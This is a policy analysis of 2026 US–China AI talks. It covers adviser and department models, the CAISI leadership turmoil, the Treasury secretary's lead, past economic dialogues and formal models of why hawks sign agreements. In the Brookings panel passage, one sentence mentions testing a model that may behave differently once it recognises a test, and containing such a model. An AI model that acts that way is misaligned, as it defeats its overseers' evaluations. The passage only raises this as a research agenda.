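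Malis offers a reason why a president might deliberately choose a mixed team. In his formal model, the president first appoints an adviser, knowing how biased the adviser is towards or against force and how willing the adviser is to criticise the president in public. A foreign challenger then considers a provocation, such as testing a weapon, and the president must decide whether to retaliate.

The adviser can influence the president only through private advice, which a biased adviser will slant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unbiased adviser would recommend retaliation after 40 per cent of provocations and a hawkish one after 70 per cent, and that the president follows the advice. A challenger who gains 1 from an unanswered provocation and loses 1 from an answered one gains 0.2 on average when the adviser is unbiased and loses 0.4 when he is hawkish, so the hawk deters him. But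 in the crises that still occur, the president will sometimes retaliate when an unbiased adviser would have recommended against it. Deterrence also works only if the president would follow the hawk's advice, which he is free to ignore.

An independent-minded adviser can also tell voters when the president has acted against their interests. This is most useful to a president from the more dovish party, because voters worry that he will be too reluctant to fight, and a credible critic gives him a reason to overcome that reluctance. For a president from the hawkish party, the same critic would restrain his use of force and weaken deterrence.

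An appointment that improves deterrence, advice or popularity leaves the president worse off on one of the other two. Malis finds that leaders of both parties should generally avoid dovish appointees, and that leaders from dovish parties should be readier to pick independents. Data on ministers in 51 democracies from 1966 to 2018 fit this fairly well. Leaders from dovish parties were more likely to appoint hawkish defence ministers than hawkish leaders were to appoint dovish ones. They were also more likely than hawkish leaders to choose someone from outside their own party. The pattern for foreign ministers was similar but weaker. Malis calls this evidence descriptive, and it doesn't show why any leader made a particular choice.

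An appointment can mislead forecasters in either direction. Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, and Gates recalled that this was partly to show foreigners that American resolve had not weakened. A forecaster who inferred Obama's views from Gates's would have missed that purpose.

### What each department knows

The best evidence for the office model, from one of Jost's co-authors, supports only part of it. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) studied what diplomats and defence officials told American presidents during Cold War crises. He argues that presidents lack the time to gather information themselves, so they leave this to advisers who run specialised departments. Some advisers mainly supply information about an adversary's politics, such as its intentions and resolve, and others about its forces.

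The division affects how sure the president feels. Counting an adversary's missiles is easier than judging whether its leader would use them, so political information is less certain. A president who hears mostly from defence officials may be more confident than one who hears mostly from diplomats, even if both groups are equally honest and competent.

Schub found that an adviser's department did not predict which policy he recommended. Diplomats were as likely as defence officials to favour the more militarily aggressive options. Schub argues that the department instead affects what an adviser knows.

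This seems hard to reconcile with the large effect of military service in the hawkishness scores. The discrepancy may arise partly because Schub compares departments, and a defence department employs civilians as well as officers. Jost and colleagues also found that adviser hawkishness mattered after they controlled for the number of people present from each department. Together the two studies suggest that advisers' departments determine the facts they bring, but not what they recommend, which depends on their disposition.

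### From force to AI risk

None of these records concerns AI, and the researchers measured hawkishness with questions about communism, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. Jost and colleagues got similar results after removing decisions about the Soviet Union, so the finding does not depend on that one country, but it is still about conflict with adversaries. An incident channel with China would count as a cooperative decision towards an adversary, and new chip controls would count as a conflictual one. The analysis does not cover the testing network, which consists of friendly governments.

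The bigger difficulty is that hawkishness towards China is a poor guide to officials' positions on its own, because an official can be hawkish without worrying about AI risk, or the reverse. A China hawk who thinks AI is just another technology will want chip controls but see no use for an incident channel. One who fears AI accidents may want both, since an accident involving a rival he distrusts is the most likely to be mistaken for an attack. Bessent, who called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI while pressing for reviews of new models, seems closer to the second kind. An official who worries about neither China nor AI risk might allow chip sales to China and skip the talks.

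Concern about AI is also less settled. The adviser model assumes that dispositions formed early last for decades, as views on the use of force often do. Officials have had only a few years to form opinions about frontier models, and in the spring of 2026 some of them changed their minds within weeks because of what Mythos could do. Schub's result may therefore apply better to AI than Jost's, because an official's department would determine which alarming facts he learned first, and those facts might shape his views more than his temperament did.

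Limited evidence suggests that Trump's advisers differ on AI about as much as Cold War advisers differed on the use of force. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) quoted a source who regarded Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in dealings with Anthropic. A forecaster who had only Trump's speeches could not have detected this difference. Nobody seems to have measured such differences systematically, but forecasters could do so by coding what each senior official has said about China and, separately, about AI risk before the negotiations they want to predict.

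Even with good scores, a forecaster would still need to know who has access to the president. In the Cold War data, advisers had more influence in formal NSC meetings than in informal ones, but Trump's AI policy does not seem to have depended much on formal meetings. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, as the "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, coordinating the departments involved. She was a political strategist, so few forecasters assessing the administration's AI views in January 2025 would have started with hers.

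Jost and colleagues add that their model may not apply when a leader punishes advisers who disagree or is extremely closed-minded. People disagree about how far either description fits Trump, but he eventually approved talks that his team had shown no interest in a year earlier.

### Four days at CAISI

Collin Burns started work as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. His previous employer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

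Accounts of Burns's removal differ. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the White House forced him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not known about his selection. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported instead that the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Both accounts could be true if Commerce was announcing a decision the White House had made. The Post's version is more convincing because it explains why Burns was replaced so quickly.

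The leader model does not easily explain why Trump's own Commerce Department chose someone from a company his administration was fighting. Like-minded appointments did not come about automatically. The model better explains why the White House removed the appointee within the week, but the reports do not mention Trump taking part, and his staff may have acted on a guess about what he would want.

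The office model explains this case reasonably well. Commerce had reason to want a director who had worked on frontier models, while the White House had to manage the quarrel with Anthropic and its political consequences. Still, three days before Burns started, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Wiles planned to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Mythos. Apparently officials could consult him but could not put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of a government office.

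Burns left before he could advise anyone on much, so his case can't test the adviser model's claim about influence. It does show that a person's former employer can affect whether they get to advise at all. The objections quoted in these reports were to Burns's former employer, not to his opinions about AI risk. Excluding people on that basis could remove many of those who know most about frontier models, since most of them have worked at one of a handful of companies. It would also narrow the range of views inside the administration. That narrowing would not show up in the Cold War biographies, which record party and military service but not quarrels with particular firms.

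Burns's removal in April correctly signaled trouble for CAISI, but it did not mean the administration was turning away from AI safety. The reported halt to CAISI's publications followed in June, and Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But three weeks after the removal, Bessent announced a protocol with China on powerful models. The officials who removed Burns were deciding who should run a small testing office, and the China talks did not depend on that office.

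Senator Budd's office (2026) addressed its letter about the halt to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, rather than to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months before October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. That was roughly when Burns was removed. In October the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. By November the centre had been renamed with "Super Intelligence" in its title, but it still had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

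Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War*, describes a trade-off for leaders. A bureaucracy gives them good information but can threaten them politically, and the arrangements that make them feel safer can stop the information from reaching them. Moving CAISI's officials closer to the White House could help or hurt. Some observers told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would tone down its findings to suit the industry. If Schub is right that departments shape what presidents know, a president with weak testers will hear about AI risks mainly from whichever department has encountered them.

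## What follows when the Treasury secretary leads AI talks

In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the AI talks with China, a job that NSC and State Department officials had done in Geneva two years earlier. The Treasury Department does not test AI models, and its diplomats mostly discuss currencies, debt and sanctions. Nothing in the administration's early statements on AI suggested that Bessent would lead the talks. How much it matters that forecasters missed this depends on how much the choice of lead department changed what the two governments discussed.

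### How the job came to Bessent

Bessent came to lead the AI talks mainly because he already led the trade talks. In May 2025, during that year's tariff fight, American and Chinese negotiators issued a joint statement in Geneva. It put Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in charge of further economic talks for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. The negotiators met in four more cities before Trump and Xi agreed on the Busan truce that autumn. In late November 2025, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents might meet up to four times in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025).

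On 6 May 2026, a week before the Beijing summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that Bessent was leading the American side of proposed AI discussions. Beijing had not yet designated a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Bessent's role made sense, since a senior official later told Axios that he and Greer were "the point guys on China".

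Mythos gave the Treasury secretary a reason to want to lead the AI talks. He had worked with the banks on the model's dangers, and in April he helped ease the dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Sources told Axios that companies and the operators of critical infrastructure trusted him. Asia Society also says that he has long been interested in AI and that his department is close to the president.

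The Treasury secretary had little competition to lead the talks. Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and national security adviser, so he ran both of the offices that had led in Geneva and was very busy. David Sacks had left the White House in March. Michael Kratsios and Jacob Helberg had suitable jobs, but Asia Society found that neither seemed to have put much effort into the governance of frontier models.

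The forecast depends on whether the trade portfolio or the alarm about Mythos counted for more. If it was the portfolio, whoever runs trade talks with China will also run the AI talks, whatever that person thinks of AI. If it was Bessent's own alarm, the AI talks could end when he leaves. The portfolio explains why the job went to him, since Bessent had been He's counterpart for almost a year before Mythos appeared. But it doesn't explain why the job came to include AI safety, because the two met repeatedly in 2025 without, as far as the public record shows, starting a dialogue on it.

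### Lutnick, Greer and the chip controls

Bessent leads AI diplomacy only with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, and his department controls chip exports. Greer handles much of the trade detail. In his own video call with He in early November, Greer pressed China on farm purchases, rare earths and other minerals (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*).

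That month Treasury and Commerce quarrelled publicly over their responsibilities in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. Bessent said on CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had for months favoured adding the company to an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Two days earlier, Axios had reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room. Commerce denied that the conversation took place.

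Commerce leads the committee that decides which firms to blacklist. State, Defense and Energy also sit on it, and it consults Treasury when appropriate. The Treasury secretary, who ran the AI talks, therefore had no regular seat on the body that set the restrictions China most wanted to discuss.

The two men also took the opposite sides from those their jobs would suggest. According to Axios's sources, Lutnick held back on chip controls because he feared escalating the trade war, a caution one might expect instead from the Treasury secretary, who had a tariff truce to protect. Commerce announced tighter controls on 16 November, but The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that officials wrote the final rule "by and at" the direction of Treasury and the NSC. Much of this account comes from Bessent and from unnamed officials who were angry with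 Lutnick, so it probably flatters Bessent. Still, the new rule suggests that he could influence chip policy, though slowly and with help.

As he left for Asia, Trump said that one of the two men wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that he understood both sides. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent played down the quarrel, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", AsiaOne reported.

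### What the lead department could have changed

The department that leads a negotiation can affect which risks come first, who represents the other side, which experts attend, what the negotiators can trade, and how often they meet. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Bessent's first announcement, the May protocol, covered only misuse by non-state actors. This is a natural first choice for a Treasury secretary, because his department has spent decades on money laundering and terrorist finance. Governments that distrust each other still cooperate against criminals in that field, and China has belonged to its main international body, the Financial Action Task Force, since 2007.

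Yet Bessent was also in charge when the Journal published its longer list of risks, which included autonomous weapons and unexpected model behaviour, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. In September he told Axios that he wanted to avoid "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems", and that the talks would cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Treasury's leadership may have determined which risk came first, but autonomous weapons and unexpected model behaviour were on the agenda by November.

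Treasury's lead has had a clearer effect on whom China sends to the talks. In Geneva the Americans had met a department head from the foreign ministry. In 2026 China first involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister, and then He Lifeng, a far more senior official who is a vice premier and Politburo member. Asia Society lists finance, domestic commerce, monetary policy and the American trade talks among his responsibilities. But China's internet regulator, which clears generative AI services for release, reports up a separate chain to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. He Lifeng can take a proposal to Xi but would need agencies run by others to carry it out, and Bessent is in much the same position in Washington.

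Approval from top leaders still matters a lot, even if the dialogue starts small, as Kyle Chan of Brookings argued at a panel there in October. He stressed the value of an official channel with "buy-in from Beijing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Trade negotiators were more prominent than AI specialists in the September talks. The participants named in Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, were Bessent, Greer, He and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. Working-level teams continued into the next day, but neither government seems to have said whether they included anyone who tests models. Beijing had wanted technical engagement rather than political talks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026) in July.

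The lack of specialists matters more for technical subjects. Bessent and He can agree without much help to warn each other of a serious incident. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on harder problems, such as how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognises a test, and how to build a test environment that reliably contains such a model. A trade negotiator can put these problems on an agenda but could not contribute to the discussion. The Commerce Department's Entity List could also affect who attends the Treasury-led talks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese bodies that can evaluate models, has been on the list since 2025, which Asia Society thinks would make its participation awkward.

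The concessions open to negotiation seem to depend on which officials take part. Lutnick joined the trade talks in London in June 2025, and Washington soon lifted restrictions on chip-design software as part of an exchange for rare earths. Reports of the September 2026 talks do not mention him taking part, and Greer said those talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. But Biden's officials also refused to bargain over controls in Geneva, where the NSC and State led the US side, so Treasury's role can't be the whole reason chips were excluded.

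Bessent can offer access for Chinese investors, which an NSC official could not easily do. He is to chair the new US-China Board of Investment. In DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China argued that the board would let Treasury shape which technologies count as sensitive, and that Treasury is less quick than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of Chinese investment. Combs treats AI itself as plainly sensitive, but considers batteries for AI data centres a harder case. There is no sign that Bessent has offered investment access in return for anything on AI safety.

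The biggest effect of Treasury's lead was probably on how often the two sides met. Biden's officials held one round of AI talks in four years. Bessent already met his counterpart several times a year, so they could add AI to the agenda without arranging a special meeting. But the AI talks also had to wait for the trade schedule. In May he said AI meetings could begin in four to eight weeks, but they began after eighteen weeks, four days before Xi was due at the White House.

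AI also gets less of a meeting when it shares the agenda with tariffs. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has three paragraphs on the September meeting's trade talks, followed by one sentence about AI. Afterwards the negotiators agreed to meet again on AI but didn't set a date, place or format.

### Earlier economic talks with China

Economic officials have led talks with China under every president since George W. Bush, and some of those talks dealt with safety or security. The table lists the main channels.

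| Channel | Who led | What it covered besides ordinary trade | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Economic Dialogue, 2006–08 | Treasury | Product safety, energy, the environment | Obama merged it into a larger dialogue |
| Strategic and Economic Dialogue, 2009–16 | State and Treasury | Climate, regional security, cyber security | Trump replaced it in 2017 |
| Comprehensive Economic Dialogue, 2017 | Treasury and Commerce | Very little | Lapsed after one meeting, under the same president |
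| Phase One agreement, 2020 | Trade Representative, with Treasury | Intellectual property, technology transfer, currency | Biden left it in place, with most of the tariffs |
| Yellen and Raimondo channels, 2023–24 | Treasury and Commerce, separately | Financial stability, export control enforcement | The working groups do not seem to have met since the 2025 handover |

Henry Paulson, Bush's Treasury secretary, set up the Strategic Economic Dialogue to discuss China's currency and access to its markets. Then in 2007 Americans discovered contaminated pet food ingredients, poisonous toothpaste and toys with lead paint, all from China, and the two governments added product safety to the agenda. That December, alongside the dialogue's third meeting, American and Chinese regulators signed two agreements, one on food and animal feed and the other on drugs and medical devices. The food agreement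 required the regulators to notify each other of a serious risk to public health within 48 hours.

This looks much like what happened with AI in 2026. A scare about dangerous products pushed a safety issue into an economic channel, and a Treasury secretary and a senior Chinese counterpart helped produce a promise of prompt warning. But the regulators who signed the 2007 agreements had inspectors and legal powers. The Food and Drug Administration opened offices in China in November 2008 and kept staff there under later presidents. So far, neither side has an agency of this kind behind the AI incident channel.

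The personal connection was also useful. During the 2008 financial crisis, when China held hundreds of billions of dollars of debt from American mortgage agencies, Paulson could call Vice Premier Wang Qishan, whom he already knew from the dialogue.

Obama gave the State Department an equal share of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Hillary Clinton and Timothy Geithner led the first round in July 2009, and their departments held eight annual rounds in all. The agenda grew to include climate change, wildlife trafficking and ocean conservation, and the published results of the diplomatic half eventually ran to more than a hundred items a year. Critics called the dialogue a talking shop. Adding the State Department to the AI talks might bring in arms control experts, but Obama's experience suggests it could also bring in many other subjects.

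In April 2017 Trump and Xi replaced this forum with four separate dialogues. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross led the economic one, which met in July. The two sides cancelled their press conferences, issued no joint statement, and never held a second round. Treasury's access to the president therefore doesn't guarantee that talks will succeed. Mnuchin was close to Trump, and both leaders supported the dialogue, but within months Trump was more interested in tariffs than in talks.

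The Biden administration divided its talks with China among several agencies. Janet Yellen's Treasury set up working groups on economic and financial questions in September 2023, and Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department created a commercial group and a separate information exchange on export control enforcement. Raimondo said she would explain the controls but not negotiate them. The NSC and the State Department handled AI safety. In August 2024 the Treasury and China's central bank exchanged letters naming contacts on each side for use in a financial emergency. That exchange is perhaps the nearest precedent for the AI incident channel, for which neither government has yet publicly named contacts.

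Written agreements and work that agencies could run by themselves survived changes of administration better than meetings between secretaries, which usually changed form or ended. The energy and environment framework that Paulson's dialogue produced in 2008 continued under Obama, as did the product safety work. Phase One remained in force under Biden, although the economist Chad Bown calculated that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion of American goods it had promised to buy. These are only a few cases, and relations with China were much worse after 2017, which would have strained any forum. But the pattern is consistent with the survival of the AI testing network in 2025, which also had permanent staff.

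US handovers interrupt the Chinese side less. Wang Qishan dealt with Paulson and then Geithner, and He Lifeng dealt with Yellen and then Bessent, because Chinese vice premiers' terms do not line up with American ones. A new Treasury secretary can therefore take over an existing relationship. Bessent did so for trade, though he did not add AI for more than a year.

### ZTE

The main worry about including AI safety in economic talks is that someone will trade it away. People usually have in mind the case of the Chinese telecom equipment maker ZTE, which involved the same president.

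In 2017 ZTE admitted shipping American technology to Iran in breach of sanctions and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and banned American firms from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, so it had to stop most of its operations within weeks.

Xi asked Trump for help. On 13 May Trump announced on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast" and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to make it happen. The next day he connected the case to the wider trade deal he was negotiating and to his personal relationship with Xi. Ross was still telling an audience in Washington that the ban was an enforcement matter, separate from trade. In June Commerce agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, another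 $400 million in escrow, a new board, and compliance monitors inside the company. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

This was issue linkage, but ZTE is an imperfect warning about Treasury because the president made the link, not the department in charge of the trade talks, and he did so against the stated position of his own Commerce Secretary. ZTE also paid heavily, so the episode was not simply a concession to China. But it shows that when officials say a security matter is not up for negotiation, the assurance lasts only until the president says otherwise. Greer's exclusion of chip controls from the September 2026 talks is one such assurance.

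Trump's second administration had already linked security to trade before the AI talks began. In the Busan truce, Washington suspended for a year a new rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Officials also shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect the truce.

### Trading chips for safety

Negotiators use linkage because it can produce agreements that neither side would accept one subject at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would gain 5 and China would lose 2 if China shared its methods for testing models, while China would gain 4 and the United States would lose 1 if the United States cut a tariff. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but if both do, the United States gains 4 overall and China gains 2.

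The package is also more fragile. If each half has a 70 per cent chance of lasting the year, independently of the other, and the failure of either ends both, the package has a 49 per cent chance. A separate AI agreement would have the full 70 per cent chance, provided China agreed to it.

China agreed to the incident channel without receiving any public concession, presumably because the channel requires almost nothing of it. Linking the channel to tariffs would add risk and gain little. A more demanding measure, such as letting foreigners examine a leading company's models, might never start without a concession, and negotiators would then have to decide what to offer.

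American specialists disagree about whether the United States should offer chips in exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI, according to views the news site Domino Theory collected in May 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap in AI. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls, because a larger lead would let the United States write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic made the related argument in a policy memo that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products faster and check them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate.

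Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider the opposite trade, loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact. He points out that controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI, and argues that Washington should therefore not treat them as non-negotiable. Paul Triolo, a consultant at the DGA Group, objects to Anthropic's memo because he thinks a strategy that publicly attributes China's progress to illicit extraction and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder.

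Much of this depends on whether China wants safety talks for their own sake. If Chinese officials fear tools like Mythos, as Lizzi Lee's account suggests, the United States need not offer concessions to get them to attend, and McGuire's approach has little downside. If they attend mainly to get chips, they should lose interest when Washington tightens the controls, as it did in November. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion, said that it departed from what the two countries had agreed, and promised "necessary measures". Two days later Xi met Trump and discussed AI anyway. This supports McGuire a little, but the meeting was already scheduled and required little of China, and Xi would have had to cancel a summit to refuse talks over the rule.

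Mallaby's trade would also need people who are not in the talks. Bessent can't loosen chip controls without Commerce, and by November he was pushing to tighten them. So far, the AI talks have not become a route to chip concessions because Treasury leads them and its secretary is tough on chips. A different secretary might not prevent that.

### Bessent's agenda or Trump's

Presidents choose who leads a negotiation, so an agenda that seems to come from the lead department may come from the president. Trump could have picked Bessent because he already wanted the kind of practical, modest deal that Bessent would bring back. If so, Trump's preferences explain the agenda, and Treasury's lead adds nothing to that explanation.

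Bessent's statement that Trump directed the dialogue is weak evidence of who had the idea, since cabinet secretaries credit the president with almost everything. In the same speech, Bessent described the boards of trade and investment first and then the dialogue, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That order fits the view that Trump saw AI as one part of a broader improvement in relations with Xi.

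Trump's first term offers a slightly better test, because the lead on China trade changed under the same president. In May 2018 Mnuchin negotiated a joint statement with Vice Premier Liu He that relied on China buying more American goods, and announced that the trade war was "on hold". Trump went ahead with tariffs nine days later. That December he put the Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, in charge, and Lighthizer pressed for enforceable rules on intellectual property and forced technology transfer. The Phase One text contains chapters on both, as well as the purchases Mnuchin had favoured. The agenda changed with the lead, but Trump had changed the lead because he wanted a harder line.

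Lutnick's conduct over chips is better evidence that departments matter in their own right. The Washington Post reported, according to The Jerusalem Post, that Trump told him three times to pursue further restrictions and that Lutnick pushed back each time. If that is accurate, a secretary who controlled the paperwork held up something the president had asked for. But delaying a rule is easier than starting a dialogue with China, and nobody has suggested that Bessent opened the AI talks against Trump's wishes.

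The American agendas in 2024 and 2026 were so similar that the lead department probably had little to do with choosing the subjects. The Biden administration, with the NSC and State in charge, and the Trump administration, with Treasury in charge, both raised misuse of AI and kept chip controls off the table. The Biden administration later agreed on human control over nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration later claimed an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. But in 2024 the Americans complained about misuse by China, while in 2026 Bessent proposed working with China against misuse by others. The second approach makes negotiation easier, and Bessent had his own reasons to prefer it, since he had just spent weeks worrying about hackers and banks.

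Trump's choice therefore seems to better explain why the talks happened, while Treasury's lead seems to better explain their rank, their timing and the first risk on the list. The talks' dependence on trade could matter more than any of these. If the tariff truce lapses in January and Bessent and He keep discussing AI, the dialogue will no longer be just an item in the trade talks.

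## Why presidents sceptical of restraint sometimes sign agreements

Trump played down the dangers of AI but still approved talks with China about them, so a forecast based on his preferences would have been wrong. An old argument in political science makes this less surprising. Voters and legislators trust an agreement more when its signer usually opposes such agreements, so a sceptic can sign deals that would hurt an enthusiast politically. The standard example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who visited communist China in 1972. If the effect is large enough, speeches against restraint could even make a deal more likely.

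### Why voters might trust a hawk's deal

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, turned the argument into a formal model. The party in power knows more about the state of the world than voters do, but voters are unsure of its ideology and may suspect it of describing the world to suit itself. A policy that goes against the party's usual leanings is less open to this suspicion. Under some conditions, the more out of character the policy is, the better the party's chances of re-election. The model covers market reforms by populist parties as well as decisions about war and peace.

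Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible deals with a rival are good for the country, and that the president can judge which ones are good better than voters can. A dove likes cooperation for its own sake, so he signs every good deal and 80 per cent of the bad ones. A hawk signs 60 per cent of the good deals and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 possible deals, the dove would sign 50 good ones and 40 bad ones, while the hawk would sign 30 good ones and 5 bad ones.

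| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Good deals signed | 50 | 30 |
| Bad deals signed | 40 | 5 |
| All deals signed | 90 | 35 |
| Chance that a signed deal is good | 50/90 = 56% | 30/35 = 86% |

Before anyone signs, voters think a deal has a 50 per cent chance of being good. The dove's signature barely changes that estimate, because he signs nearly everything, while the hawk's signature raises it to 86 per cent.

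The difference matters more when voters distrust the rival. If they think only a fifth of possible deals are good, the same calculation gives a 24 per cent chance that a deal the dove has signed is good, and a 60 per cent chance for one the hawk has signed. A voter who wants better than even odds would then support the hawk's deal and oppose the dove's.

But the hawk signs only 35 deals, compared with the dove's 90, and turns down 20 good ones. Even if Congress and the public accept all the hawk's deals, the dove still completes more unless they block over 61 per cent of the dove's deals (1 − 35/90). A forecaster should therefore expect more agreements from the hawk only if domestic opposition usually defeats the dove's.

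A hawk's signature can also persuade voters only if it is evidence about something they care about. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter 1998) distinguishes issues that depend on information, where everyone could in principle agree on a policy once they knew the facts, from issues that depend on values, where knowing the facts would not be enough to produce agreement. Whether an incident channel with China would prevent accidents is mostly a question of information. But someone who thinks it wrong to cooperate with the Chinese Communist Party at all has no reason to change his mind because a hawk signed.

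Voters may also reward a hawk for signing a deal because it makes him look more moderate. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two distrustful states that use two rounds of dealings to find out whether they can cooperate. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, takes from Schultz the point that diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party towards the median voter, whereas a dove who negotiates looks even more dovish.

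### President Richards and the Arctic

Experiments can test this on voters. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reports a series of them. In one, which Mattes and Weeks (2018) described for a general audience, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Respondents read about an imaginary President Richards in 2027, a time of high tension with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether Richards was known as a hawk or a dove, and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. Half of the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled Arctic exercises, and half that he had left things as they were.

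Compared with doing nothing, conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost significantly more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval overall, while the dove was still worse off than if he had done nothing.

Answers to follow-up questions supported both proposed reasons. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

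The researchers assigned reputation and party separately, so they could distinguish the effect of being a hawk from that of being a Republican. The experiment's rival and date are also close to those of the AI talks. But withdrawing troops is a much bigger concession than agreeing to warn each other of accidents, so the penalty for an AI channel would probably be smaller for both hawks and doves. That would also shrink the hawk's advantage, which is the difference between the two penalties.

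The researchers also told respondents about Richards's reputation, but real voters may have no such label in mind. In a December 2023 YouGov poll, 20 per cent of Americans considered themselves hawks on foreign policy, 31 per cent considered themselves doves, and about half weren't sure.

The other side's reputation also matters. In an article on Trump's negotiations with the Taliban, Weeks and Mattes reported that Americans are wary of peace agreements with foreign hawks because they suspect the hawks' promises are insincere. Americans who see Xi as a hawk might distrust an AI agreement with him even if a hawkish US president signed it.

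### What doves pay for votes

*The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, argues that a dovish president who needs Senate votes can make up for his lack of credibility by offering something else. The paper combines a formal model with case studies of four nuclear arms agreements.

Each politician in the model weighs consumption at home against an international prize that the two countries divide according to their military effort. If *m* is the share of resources his country spends on its military and *n* is the rival's share, his payoff is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*). The first term is what remains for consumption. The second is his country's share of the prize multiplied by *g*, the value he puts on the prize, which is higher for hawks.

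Suppose a treaty would cut *m* from 0.40 to 0.32 and *n* from 0.25 to 0.20, a reduction of a fifth in each. Let *g* be 1 for a dove and 2.25 for a hawk. All these values are invented.

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove's payoff | 1.215 | 1.295 | 1.241 |
| Hawk's payoff | 1.985 | 2.065 | 1.943 |

Hawkish and dovish presidents both prefer a treaty the rival keeps to no treaty. A dove also prefers a treaty the rival breaks to no treaty, because he wanted to spend less on weapons anyway. A hawk would sign only if he expected the rival to comply, so a senator who can't tell whether the rival will comply can learn something from a hawk's signature but not from a dove's.

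A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who knows as much as the president does and is hawkish enough for colleagues to trust. The senator can demand concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still learn something from the endorsement when they know about these concessions, because the endorser would demand more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

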